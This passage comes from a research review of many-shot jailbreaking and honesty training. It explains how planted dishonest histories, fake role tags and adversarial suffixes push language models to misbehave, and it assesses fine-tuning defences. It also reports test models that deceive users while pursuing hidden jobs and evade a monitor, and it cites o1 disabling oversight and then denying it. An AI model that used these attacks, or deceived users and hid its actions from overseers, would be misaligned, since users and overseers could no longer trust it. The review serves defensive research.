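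In the Bayesian account, it also matters who writes the assistant's turns. Wolf and colleagues show that getting a model to misbehave through a real conversation takes more text than doing so with a single long prompt, because the model's own good replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component. A planted history replaces those replies with bad ones.

### How models process false examples

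In the mechanism most relevant to honesty, models pick up a pattern of wrong answers from their prompt. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied this in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models up to 40 labelled examples from 14 text classification datasets, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In one condition all labels were correct. In the other, each class consistently carried another class's label throughout the prompt. With 40 examples, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate after false labels than after correct ones, and the gap tended to grow with the number of examples. The model had picked up the false pattern, since it increasingly chose the swapped label over other wrong ones.

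They then read off the answer that each layer of the network would give if the computation stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar after true and false examples. It diverged at a particular depth, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J for all but two datasets, and beyond that depth the false examples lowered accuracy. Switching off the later attention heads raised GPT-J's accuracy after false examples from 37% to 48% and lowered it by about one point after true ones. Some of these heads attend to the false labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five of them closed 39% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples on average.

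This may explain the fixed slope. If the model works out a proper answer first and late heads then pull it towards whatever the context contains, training could strengthen the proper answer and leave the copying intact, which would raise the intercept without changing the slope. Instruction tuning, a form of SFT, did not remove the effect in the three tuned models examined.

The evidence for this is indirect. Halawi and colleagues measured accuracy rather than NLL curves, and did not train models to resist the examples. Most of the gap remained after they removed the five heads, and switching off the late heads did not help at all in the larger GPT-NeoX. Removing such heads from a model under a many-shot attack and checking whether α falls would be a decisive test, but neither they nor Anil and colleagues did this.

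The result also doesn't amount to lying, because forty consistently swapped labels can look like an instruction to use the labels in a new way, and a model that follows it isn't deceiving anybody. This holds even if the model knows the right answer and outputs the wrong one, as Halawi and colleagues conjecture with some evidence from the early layers. A history in which the assistant gives a buyer false mileage figures can't be interpreted so innocently.

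None of these accounts is generally accepted. Chen and colleagues, who treat the examples as a kind of implicit fine-tuning, wrote in 2026 that the mechanism behind many-shot jailbreaking "remains unexplained".

### Is a higher intercept enough?

Anil and colleagues concede that raising the intercept might be enough for a model with a limited context window. A developer could in principle raise it until the failure point lies beyond the longest prompt the model accepts. With α = 0.5 and a failure threshold of 1, a window that holds 1,000 shots requires a C of about 32.

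But the longest context window grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million over 2023, a factor of 2,500. At α = 0.5, a developer would have to multiply C by 50 to keep up. The team considers capping the context length undesirable because it makes the model less useful.

Their main doubt is that other pressures can lower the intercept again. They combined the many-shot attack with a trick that adds an opening line to every question, in which the assistant agrees to answer step by step. On requests about regulated goods, the combination produced more harmful answers at every prompt length. If such a trick halves C at α = 0.5, the attacker needs only a quarter as many shots. Results were more mixed for a string of 20 tokens optimised to make the model comply, which had a large effect with no examples but a much smaller one in long prompts.

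Anil and colleagues leave open whether a different kind of fine-tuning could change the slope or the offset instead. A system prompt that gives the model a reason to lie, like those in the MASK benchmark, might add to the pressure from a dishonest history. If fine-tuning had only raised the intercept, the model would then start lying after fewer turns than a test without that prompt had indicated. Neither study tested a dishonest history together with such a prompt.

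## Can fine-tuning on long prefixes flatten the slope?

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Ackerman and Panickssery report flattening the slope by fine-tuning a small open model on histories of up to 65 shots, whereas Anil and colleagues had trained on at most 10. After fine-tuning, extra shots no longer made bad answers more likely on insults or on two of three sets of harmful questions. On the third set, bad answers still became more likely with extra shots, but about half as fast as before. The study did not test whether the model lied to its user.

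### How they trained the model

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They built two kinds of bad history, one in which the assistant answers harmful questions and one in which it insults a user who has asked something harmless. For each length, they drew 24 final questions and filled the prefix with other question-and-answer pairs, or shots, from the same collection. The histories ran from 8 to 65 shots for insults and from 8 to 49 for harmful questions. If they used every length in those ranges, roughly 2,400 of the about 4,000 training examples were bad histories.

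Each bad history ended in a recovery turn, which was a refusal if the final question was harmful and a polite answer if it was harmless. Ackerman and Panickssery masked all the other turns.

Half of the bad histories used Llama's real role tags. The other half put the whole invented dialogue inside a single user message, with made-up labels such as "Assistant" in brackets, because an attack takes this form when inputs are sanitized. The experimenters chose the labels at random for each prompt, and in some training examples they also made them inconsistent within the dialogue.

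The rest of the data was meant to protect the model's ordinary abilities. It included everyday and scientific conversations, where the model learned to reproduce every assistant turn, and a small number of number-sequence puzzles. The model has to infer each puzzle's rule from worked examples in the user's message, so a model that had learned to ignore everything in its prompt would fail. Training updated all layers in one pass through the data at a low learning rate.

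### Slopes and intercepts

Ackerman and Panickssery took 100 final questions from each of four collections and placed 0 to 48 shots before each question, in steps of two. "Harmful1" and "Insults" are held-out questions from the collections they trained on. "Harmful2" and "Harmful3" come from collections the model did not see in training. At each length they measured the NLL per token of a bad answer, and they fitted a straight line to the results.

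Each cell in the table gives the line's intercept, then its slope. A negative slope means more shots make the bad answer more likely. The columns with fake tags show results under input sanitization.

| Questions | Untuned | Untuned, fake tags | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, fake tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 1.07, −0.056 | 1.12, −0.046 | 1.25, −0.029 | 1.26, −0.033 |
| Harmful2 | 1.48, −0.032 | 1.51, −0.011 | 1.43, +0.036 | 1.63, +0.010 |
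| Harmful3 | 1.54, −0.036 | 1.54, −0.025 | 1.43, +0.006 | 1.51, +0.003 |
| Insults | 2.10, −0.057 | 2.31, −0.062 | 2.26, +0.003 | 2.32, +0.027 |

Fine-tuning flattened the slope on all four sets. The slope was close to zero on Insults and Harmful3 and positive on Harmful2, where a longer run of harmful answers made another harmful answer slightly less likely. Perhaps the model had learned to treat a long run of bad answers as a sign that a refusal should follow.

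Harmful1 was the exception. Its slope was still −0.029 after training (confidence interval −0.034 to −0.023), even though the model had trained on questions from the same collection. The examples may still have taught the model how answers in this collection are worded, which would make a pre-written harmful answer more probable without making the model more willing to give one.

Sanitization alone had a smaller effect. Ackerman and Panickssery write that it flattened the slope across their four sets, but their table shows this only for the three harmful sets. On Insults, the slope steepened from −0.057 to −0.062.

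They also had the models answer the final question after the longest history, which was 28 shots for Harmful3 and 48 for the others. Two judge models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, decided whether each reply was appropriate. The table gives the percentage of replies each judged appropriate, with Claude's figure first.

| Questions | Untuned | Untuned, fake tags | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, fake tags |
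|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 56 / 54 | 99 / 99 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 97 |
| Harmful2 | 71 / 71 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Harmful3 | 79 / 78 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 96 | 100 / 99 |
| Insults | 4 / 3 | 27 / 46 | 100 / 97 | 99 / 98 |

The largest change was on insults. After 48 insulting replies, the untuned model answered appropriately 3–4% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 97–100% of the time. In an example from Harmful3, the user requests an email persuading a named person to click on a link. The untuned model wrote a fake security warning, and the fine-tuned model refused because the email could be a phishing scam.

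Fake tags alone stopped the untuned model from answering harmful questions, but not from insulting people. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect the tags worked partly because an 8-billion-parameter model has trouble parsing unfamiliar labels. A larger model might parse them easily, and sanitization would then protect it less. The two authors recommend combining fine-tuning with sanitization, but the evidence for doing so comes from the NLL, since the fine-tuned model's replies were already almost all appropriate without sanitization.

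### What the fitted lines imply for longer histories

The slopes that Ackerman and Panickssery report appear to be the change in NLL each time the number of shots doubles, not the exponent α of a power law. For Harmful1, they expect the fine-tuned model to reach their estimated failure level, an NLL of about 1.0, at about 2⁸ (256) shots. A line that starts at 1.25 and falls by 0.029 per doubling reaches 1.0 at about 390 shots, which is near their figure. A power law that starts at 1.25 with α = 0.029 would reach 1.0 only at about 2,200 shots.

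This makes the flattening more convincing, because on these axes adding a constant to the NLL at every length (a higher K) would raise the line without changing its steepness, and multiplying the NLL by a constant above 1 would make the line steeper. The line is also flatter after training on the log-log axes that Anil and colleagues used. Between 1 and 48 shots, the fitted Harmful1 line falls from 1.07 to 0.76 before training and from 1.25 to 1.09 after it, so the average log-log slope changes from about −0.09 to about −0.04.

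In this projection, however, Ackerman and Panickssery give the wrong context window for the model. They estimate that 256 shots take up about 32,000 tokens and call this four times the model's window of 8,192 tokens. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists a window of 128,000 tokens, and 8,192 was the limit for its predecessor, Llama 3. The projected failure point is therefore well inside the window, and someone could have tested it.

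At their implied rate of 125 tokens per shot, the full window holds about 1,000 shots. The fitted line for the fine-tuned model gives an NLL of about 0.96 there. The untuned model had roughly the same NLL after four shots, when the judges accepted 93–96% of its replies. If the line stays straight over a twentyfold increase in length, and a given NLL always means the same failure rate, the fine-tuned model would fail on only a few per cent of the questions even with a full window. The second assumption fails in their data. For the untuned model with fake tags, the line gives a lower NLL of 0.86 at 48 shots, but the judges accepted more of the replies (99%).

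Longer tests would also be worthwhile because length itself may matter most. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran many-shot jailbreaks of up to 128,000 tokens with different instructions, topics, formats and example densities, and concluded that context length was the main factor in how well the attack worked. If so, resistance at 8,000 tokens is weak evidence of resistance at 128,000.

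### Did training damage the model's other abilities?

A model could resist bad histories simply by refusing more often or paying less attention to its prompt. To check for excessive refusal, Ackerman and Panickssery used 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that look harmful. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the untuned model. It also refused slightly more of the harmful ones, but that difference was not significant.

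The test of in-context learning used an artificial task. The prompt shows strings of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by a string of 16 labels for odd and even, with no instructions, so the model must work out the rule from up to 64 examples. The fine-tuned and untuned models performed almost identically, which suggests that training hadn't made the model ignore examples in general. But the task is similar to the number puzzles in the training data, and it doesn't test whether the model can still pick up, say, a house style from earlier product descriptions.

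The results for conversation were more mixed. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups, GPT-4 gave the untuned model an average of 7.85 and the fine-tuned one 7.73, a difference well within the noise. But when the judges compared replies to ordinary conversations side by side, they preferred the untuned model in 52–59% of cases and the fine-tuned one in 18–23%. Ackerman and Panickssery read some of the replies and found that the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. They expect a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations to fix this. The judges did prefer the fine-tuned model's refusals, which addressed the specific request and offered to help with something else.

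These checks don't test whether the model will answer a harmless question after a long run of harmful answers. The conversations in the harmful-question training and test sets always end with a harmful question, and the conversations with refusals contain no bad answers. A model that had learned to refuse everything after a long run of harmful answers would therefore pass, even though it would be useless to a user who changed the subject. The insult histories end with harmless questions, and the model answered those properly. The 2024 training covered this case by mixing harmful and harmless turns.

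Honest answers after a dishonest history may also be harder to teach than refusals. A model can refuse nearly every harmful request in much the same words, but a chatbot that has been giving a buyer false mileage figures has to find the true figure in its prompt and state it. This training did not require anything similar.

### Two alternatives they tried

In a second experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery left some of the bad turns unmasked, so that in some histories the model also learned to reproduce the fake assistant's replies after a number of shots. They reasoned that the model would then have to predict harmful text inside the user's message and a refusal in its own turn, which should teach it to tell fake labels from genuine tags.

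The slopes became much flatter, and the model's replies and other abilities looked good in the tests. The researchers still judged the method "too dangerous to move forward with", because the model might be learning the bad behaviour itself. Their caution seems right to me, since the training taught the model to write harmful answers in certain contexts, and a few evaluations can't show that it will never do so in others.

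They also tried to mark authorship inside the network, both while the model was running and during fine-tuning. They added one vector to the activations of the user's text and another to the assistant's, so that the model could in principle tell who had written each token. A weak vector had no effect on the attack, and a strong one disrupted normal use of the context as well. In one exercise the model learned to pick out the assistant's tokens perfectly, but this didn't help it refuse after a bad history, evidently because it hadn't learned to act on that information.

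### Why did the 2024 training leave the slope unchanged?

The two studies differ in several ways, and neither tested those differences one at a time. If more training has a larger effect, the amount of training can't explain why their results differ. Ackerman and Panickssery's 4,000 examples, at no more than 8,192 tokens each, total at most 33 million tokens, compared with about a billion in the 2024 fine-tuning.

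Ackerman and Panickssery credit the fake tags, writing that without such examples in the training data, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. This could be true, because labels that keep changing might force the model to recognise a pasted conversation by its content. But they give no numbers for this comparison, and it concerns only generalisation, so it doesn't show that the slope would have stayed the same on the training collections without the tags.

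I think the length of the training histories is a more likely explanation. Training on short histories puts little pressure on a model to flatten its slope, as the invented numbers for the 2024 training illustrated. At 48 shots the untuned Llama insulted the user almost every time, so every long insult history put strong pressure on it to change.

Ackerman and Panickssery trained on 8 or more shots and tested on 0 to 48, so most of their training histories fall towards the long end of the test range. The 2024 training covered only the short end of its test range. If training raises resistance mainly at the lengths it covers, Ackerman and Panickssery's training will flatten the curve, but the 2024 training will not.

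The slightly lower intercepts on Harmful2 and Harmful3 after fine-tuning fit this explanation. The fitted lines for Harmful3 cross at about six shots, just below the shortest training history. After four shots, the judges accepted 92–93% of the fine-tuned model's replies on Harmful3 and 97% of the untuned model's, but this difference is not significant. The explanation can't be complete, because the 2024 training also raised the NLL at lengths beyond 10 shots. Still, the explanation raises the possibility that Ackerman and Panickssery's flat line bends down again somewhere past 65.

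Model size could matter too, because larger models often learn faster from their context. A slope that is easy to flatten in an 8-billion-parameter model may be harder to flatten in a much larger one. Ackerman and Panickssery mention size only to explain why sanitization worked so well. They did no reinforcement learning, so they leave open whether longer histories would change the 2024 RL result.

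The difference in what the studies plotted explains little. Averaging the NLL over tokens instead of summing it divides the curve by the answer length, which shifts it on log-log axes but doesn't change its slope if the answers are equally long. Switching from log-log to semi-log axes doesn't remove the flattening either, as the conversion for Harmful1 showed.

The evidence therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that supervised fine-tuning can make a small model's resistance nearly independent of history length over the lengths it trained on. That already goes beyond what Anil and colleagues achieved. Testing the stronger claim, that training changes how the model responds to bad examples at any length, would require histories much longer than those in training.

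### How long do the training examples need to be?

Training a model on histories as long as any it will meet soon becomes expensive. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that much shorter examples can be enough, though for a different kind of attack, the adversarial suffix. This is a string of tokens that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. A search algorithm tries replacements for each token until the model becomes likely to comply. In adversarial training, developers run such an attack on their own model and then train it to refuse the resulting prompts, usually while also training it to answer ordinary requests.

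The main claim is that defending against suffixes of length M only requires training on suffixes of length proportional to √M. If attackers made their suffixes 100 times longer, developers would need to make the training suffixes only 10 times longer.

The proof concerns a much simpler model, a single attention layer without the usual non-linear step, which solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains N pairs of an input x and a label y, where y = w·x for some hidden vector w, followed by one more input whose label the model has to predict. The attacker appends M further pairs and may shift the input of each by a limited distance, so that it no longer matches its label. Fu and colleagues train the model against the worst shifts for one value of M, called M_train, and then attack it with another, M_test. They prove that the prediction error is at most

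O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where d is the number of dimensions of x and O(·) leaves out constant factors.

The last term contains the square-root rule, which has a rough explanation. The attacker's shifts add up over the appended pairs, so their effect on the prediction grows in proportion to M_test, and the squared error grows as M_test². Training against the attack makes the model give less weight to its prompt. When the attack dominates, that weight shrinks as 1/M_train², which multiplies the squared error by a factor that shrinks as 1/M_train⁴. The term therefore stays constant as long as M_train grows in proportion to √M_test.

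This is encouraging about how much training is needed, but it doesn't imply a flatter slope. The last term grows as the square of M_test for any M_train. On log-log axes, increasing M_train would shift that line down without changing its slope, much as raising the intercept shifts the NLL line up. In this theory, adversarial training delays the failure, and the fourth power makes the delay long.

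The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the error, so the actual error could follow a different rule. The bound is loose, too. If the inputs have a variance of 1 in each dimension, a model that ignored its prompt and always predicted 0 would have an average error of d/2 under any attack, while the full bound in the paper is never below 2d. A model could therefore satisfy the bound either by learning to resist misleading examples or by ignoring examples altogether. The difference is crucial for a chat assistant, which has to use the conversation to be of any help.

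### Tests on real models

Fu and colleagues tested the rule on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained each one with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, produced by a search method called GCG, and attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. They measured the share of 100 harmful requests that the model complied with.

When the test attack was also GCG, the correlation between its success rate and √M_test / M_train was above 0.7 in all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every setting. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

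This correlation doesn't show that the square root is needed. Success rates fall as training suffixes get longer and rise as test suffixes get longer, so a ratio without the square root would probably correlate with them too. The tests also cover a limited range, since the longest attack was only 2.4 times as long as the longest training suffix.

Results for other attacks were less consistent. With two suffix methods, BEAST and GCQ, the correlation was significant in only some models, and it was 0.0 for GCQ on Llama-3-8B. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on a single attack may not prepare a model for unseen ones. With two further methods there was mostly no correlation, which they attribute to training having reduced attack success to nearly zero.

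The experiments also included two attacks that don't use suffixes. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional scenario, succeeded on 76% of requests to Vicuna-7B before this training and on none after training with 20-token suffixes. Training helped less against PAIR, in which another language model writes and rewrites the prompt. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% to between 42% and 55%, and longer training suffixes didn't lower it further.

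### Why suffixes are a poor model of a dishonest history

PAIR suggests that a rule about suffixes may be a poor guide to text that people or models write naturally, and a dishonest history is much closer to such text than a suffix is. A search algorithm chooses each token of a suffix for its effect on one model, and the result is often gibberish. The turns in a lying or flattering history are ordinary sentences that influence the model by repeating a pattern. A suffix also sits in the user's message, whereas a history puts the bad behaviour in the assistant's own turns.

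The theorem also assumes that the attacker's part of the prompt is no longer than some fixed multiple of the honest part, so that it doesn't outweigh the original examples. This assumption can fail in a many-shot jailbreak, or in a long session in which the assistant has flattered the student from the start, because the bad turns can make up almost the whole prefix.

The 2024 results are another reason for doubt. If the square-root rule applied to shots with a constant of about 1, training on up to 10 shots would protect a model against about 100. In the 2024 tests, resistance kept falling at the same rate as before training, up to 30 shots. These results don't support applying the rule to conversations, but they don't refute it either, because the constant is unknown and the rule allows resistance to decline with length.

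The practical reason for using short examples is also weaker for histories. Fu and colleagues wanted to avoid the hours it takes to search for long suffixes, but bad histories require no search. Developers can assemble them at any length from existing question-and-answer pairs, as Ackerman and Panickssery did, and need only the extra memory and computation that long prompts use. Llama 3.1's full context window would hold about a thousand of Ackerman and Panickssery's shots. Training on 65 and testing on 1,000 would show whether the curve stays flat.

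## What does training on conversations that contain lies teach a model?

Several groups have trained models on short conversations in which the assistant deceives the user and then confesses. These experiments measure honesty itself, unlike those on harmful answers and insults. A model trained on both the lie and the confession becomes much more likely to confess in very different situations, but it also starts giving false answers to questions it used to get right. Training on the confession alone mostly avoids this problem, but it seems to make a model more honest only if the model would have lied in the training conversations.

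### How an untrained model responds to a planted lie

A single planted lie does not necessarily make a model dishonest. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) put either a correct or a false answer to a school-level question into the assistant's first turn, then asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, whether that answer was true. Without additional training, the model replied correctly in 98% of 800 such conversations.

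In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested the effect of pressure by planting answers to 100 exam questions in GPT-4.1's first turn and varying the system prompt. They measured how often the model disowned a wrong answer, minus how often it disowned a correct one. The untrained model readily admitted wrong answers when it had no system prompt, but mostly stopped when a prompt told it to defend its answer. Since the questions came from the same set, the prompt presumably changed the model's willingness to admit errors, not its ability to spot them. Part of the change is obedience, though, because the prompt gives the model an instruction as well as a reason to lie.

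Models can be more likely to stick to lies about their own actions than to planted falsehoods about trivia. Li and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which OpenAI's o1 took a malicious action, such as disabling an oversight mechanism, and then mostly denied it when asked.

### Self-report fine-tuning

Li and colleagues wanted a model that would answer truthfully when an auditor asks what it has been doing. Their method, self-report fine-tuning, starts from 385 factual questions in 12 school subjects. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and a second model checked them. Each question appears in two training conversations, one in which the assistant answers correctly and one in which it answers falsely. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. For example, when asked for the term for cell death caused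 by injury or disease, the assistant says "apoptosis" (the right answer is necrosis). The user asks whether that was truthful, and the assistant says no.

Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 for three passes on these 770 conversations, a small dataset for fine-tuning. They included both assistant turns in the loss, so the model learned to produce the false answer as well as the confession. After training, it gave false answers to 39% of held-out questions of the same kind, but it still reported correctly on planted answers 96% of the time.

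The main tests were far removed from trivia. In four tasks, a system prompt gave the model an ordinary job and a hidden one, and told it to keep the hidden one secret:

| Task | Ordinary job | Hidden job |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | Book travel for conference visitors | Book American Airlines despite higher prices |
| Day trip | Organise a trip to a national park | Share a user's location with an outside address indefinitely |
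| Email | Tutor a user | Get the user's email address |
| Link | Tutor a user | Get the user to receive a suspicious link |

Li and colleagues interrogated the model after the tasks, which lasted 20 to 150 turns. They graded its answers with the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of its confessions that were true and R is the share of hidden jobs it confessed to. On a direct multiple-choice question about hidden goals, the untrained model scored 0 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. The fine-tuned model scored between 0.81 and 0.89 on questions about transparency and compliance, but only 0.32 and 0.55 on questions about whether its behaviour was harmful or unsafe.

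They also asked the model to describe the hidden job and checked which of three predefined details it disclosed in at least half of ten interrogations. The untrained model disclosed none. The fine-tuned model disclosed all of them in the day-trip task, 55% in the flights and email tasks, and 28% in the link task. Interrogations worked best when they opened with a choice between two statements, because the model then built on its honest first reply. When they opened with a broad question, the model denied or refused more often. Earlier honesty seems to influence later answers much as earlier dishonesty does.

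The result is less impressive than the F1 score suggests. The fine-tuned model pursued its hidden jobs as successfully as before and evaded an automated monitor about as often. It still deceived the user throughout the conversation and became candid only when asked. It also sometimes confessed to hidden jobs it did not have. The paper's text gives a rate of 0–1% for this, but its appendix lists 43 false confessions in 400 interrogations on the two tutoring tasks. A model that confesses too readily isn't honest either, though this rate is low enough for an auditor to find the confessions useful.

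The model can also pass the test by being disobedient, because the system prompt ordered it to keep quiet. Any training that makes it less likely to follow system prompts will therefore look like honesty training. Li and colleagues checked this with 247 conflicts between a system instruction and a user instruction, none of which involved lying. The untrained model followed the system instruction 72% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 61%. They conclude that weaker compliance probably contributes to the confessions but can't explain all of them. That seems plausible, since compliance fell by only 11 points while detection went from nothing to nearly perfect. They also say that settling the question would require a test in which confessing breaks no instruction.

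### Does the model have to practise the lie?

Training a model to give false answers seems a strange way to make it honest, so Li and colleagues trained on each turn separately. One version masked the first turn, and the other removed the second. The table gives their results on held-out questions and on the conflicts between instructions.

| Training | Correct first answers | Correct self-reports | Followed the system instruction |
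|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 72% |
| Lie and confession | 61% | 96% | 61% |
| Lie only | 66% | 73% | 29% |
| Confession only | 95% | 96% | 78% |

Outside the hidden-job tests, the model trained only on confessions looks like the best of the three. It kept its factual accuracy, followed instructions slightly more often than before, and reported correctly on planted answers. On the hidden-job tests, however, it lost most of the benefit. It disclosed none of the details in any of the four tasks and was much worse at detecting hidden jobs in two of them.

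The first row suggests an explanation. GPT-4.1 already reported correctly on 98% of planted answers, so training it to do so would change its weights little. Training on the lies creates a tendency that confession training then has to correct. In the third row, a model that learned only to lie became much worse at admitting its lies. Li and colleagues similarly propose that the lies make the model less truthful on these questions, so the confession training has a bigger effect.

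Two further variants fit this account. In one, Li and colleagues kept the lie masked but added a system prompt instructing the model to answer falsely, and part of the benefit returned. In the other, they trained on both turns with a system prompt instructing the model to admit its mistakes, and the disclosures disappeared in two of the four tasks. The prompt already explains the confession, so the model can learn to follow the instruction without becoming more honest in general. Disclosure rose in two tasks when the prompt instead described an assistant that values honesty above everything. The results are too uneven to yield a rule for writing such prompts.

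This matters for dishonest histories because the usual remedy is to mask the bad turns, and Ackerman and Panickssery judged training on them too dangerous. Li and colleagues showed that masking fails when the model would have recovered without help, but they did not show that it fails in general.

### Should the model admit what is false or what it believes is false?

A confession is honest only if the model thinks its earlier answer was wrong. In most of Li and colleagues' training data, the model's beliefs match the truth because the questions are easy. To separate belief from truth, they used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 had answered wrongly ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one model to disown the wrong answer, in line with the facts, and another to stand by it, in line with what GPT-4.1 apparently believed.

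Training that matched the facts lost most of the effect on the hidden-job tests, while training that matched the model's beliefs kept much of it, even though the model was learning to vouch for false statements. So the model seems to generalise from the match between its reports and its beliefs. A developer who builds honesty data from an answer key alone could teach the model to contradict its own beliefs instead of reporting them.

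The self-reports in the training data also have to be accurate. When Li and colleagues reversed a random 10% of them, the model disclosed less. However, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary instruction data increased disclosure.

### Supplied lies and the model's own mistakes

A drawback of self-report fine-tuning is that the model learns to answer questions falsely. Chaurasia and colleagues tried to avoid this by replacing the supplied falsehoods with mistakes that GPT-4.1 makes on its own.

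The two papers use "on-policy" and "off-policy" in opposite ways. Li and colleagues call their false answers on-policy because the model has learned to produce them by the end of training. Chaurasia and colleagues call the same recipe off-policy, as is usual, because the answers come from outside the model and it would not have given them before training.

To collect the mistakes, Chaurasia and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 each question from a large set of multiple-choice exam questions ten times and kept those it answered correctly 40–80% of the time. They built two versions of each: an off-policy version with a wrong option that the model never chose, and an on-policy version with a wrong answer that it did choose. Both versions used the same questions and dialogue format. They trained one model on each version, with 976 or 1,188 conversations depending on the answer format.

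Training on supplied lies transferred much further than training on the model's own mistakes. Chaurasia and colleagues repeated the planted-answer test with a system prompt that told the model to argue for its answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on supplied lies scored 48, while the one trained on its own mistakes scored 5, the same as the untrained model. Both trained models did well under the milder instruction to defend their answer. On the two hidden-job tutoring tasks, the supplied-lie model scored close to the maximum when asked directly about its hidden job, and the others scored much lower. Under open-ended questioning, only the supplied-lie model reliably disclosed the job.

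The cost was large as well. Chaurasia and colleagues tested the models on short factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly:

| Model | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Trained on supplied lies | 48% |
| Li and colleagues' original model | 43% |
| Trained on its own mistakes | 11% |
| Untrained GPT-4.1 | 9%, or "essentially 0%" |

The post gives two figures for the untrained model, 0% in its summary and 9% in its results. Both could be right if the researchers selected the questions in one run and tested the model in another, since a model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. Training on the model's own mistakes did almost no harm if the fair baseline is 9%, but some harm if it is 0%. Either way, the gap between the two methods is 37 points.

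The 43% also qualifies Li and colleagues' conclusion that the habit of answering falsely had not spread far beyond the training questions. They found no significant loss on three hard benchmarks in science, mathematics and expert knowledge, but the habit did spread to ordinary factual questions from an unrelated dataset. It may depend on the format more than the subject, because short questions with short answers look much like the training conversations, whereas the benchmarks mostly call for reasoning. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the method is suitable for auditing a model but not for training one that people will use.

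It isn't clear why supplied lies work better. The model might believe its own mistakes, so training it to disown them would teach something other than honesty, much as with the very hard questions. Chaurasia and colleagues tested this by comparing mistakes that GPT-4.1 made in about 13% of its attempts with mistakes it made in about 65%. The two resulting models did almost equally well on the hidden-job test, and both did far worse than the model trained on supplied lies. This counts against the idea that the training works less well the more strongly the model believes the mistake. However, the model's belief in an answer it never gives is about zero by construction, so the experiment can't show whether supplied lies work better because the model firmly rejects them or because they come from outside.

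The model trained on its own mistakes also didn't simply learn to disown whatever it says. Both models rejected 89% of wrong answers that GPT-4.1 would never give, but the model trained on its own mistakes more often disowned answers GPT-4.1 does give (47% against 27%). Chaurasia and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism, and they tested only one closed model, mostly with one random seed.

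The model's own mistakes in this study came from questions on which GPT-4.1 was unsure, so by the usual definition they were inaccurate rather than dishonest. The comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained to confess to statements it knew were false when it made them.

### Training on the honest reply only

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to generate honesty data from about 10,000 system prompts that push the assistant towards deceiving the user. They trained only on the honest replies. In the "Goals" half of the data, the user asks whether the assistant has any deceptive instructions, and the assistant says yes and describes them. In the "Follow-up" half, the assistant lies first. For example, a system prompt tells a car adviser to play down serious faults, and when a driver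 reports a grinding noise from the brakes, the assistant calls it normal. The driver then asks whether that advice was honest, and the assistant admits that it was not.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the result on five sets of questions unrelated to the training data. In two of these, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lied under pressure from its prompt. The other three used models the team had trained to hide something, such as a secret instruction, a goal or an ability to solve maths problems. The researchers counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it to be false, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. On average, the fine-tuning raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on code, instructions or web text had a clearly smaller effect, so the gain did not come merely from overwriting the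 earlier training.

Honesty training can therefore work even when the lie is masked, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. The results probably differ because of what the models would have said without the training. Wang and colleagues' system prompts encourage deception, so their model would often have lied in the training conversations, and training on honest replies could correct that. GPT-4.1 had no such reason to lie about a trivia question. This explanation is an inference, because no experiment has compared the two kinds of data on the same model.

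In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on the Goals half of the data alone made models most honest in their own answers, although Goals resembles one of the five test sets, which would favour it. Training on Follow-up alone, the half whose conversations have a lie in the history, made models best at classifying statements as lies. Wang and colleagues measured lie detection as the probability that a model rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth. Asking the untrained model gave 0.82 on average, and the best combination of honesty training and prompting gave 0.88.

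Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, adapted these two kinds of data to models that were not built to test lying. Chinese open-weight models often give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. The team trained two Qwen3 models on honest replies to unrelated questions, again masking the earlier lie, and then asked them 90 questions on censored topics. For the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, the share of known facts revealed across ten replies rose from 26% to 73%.

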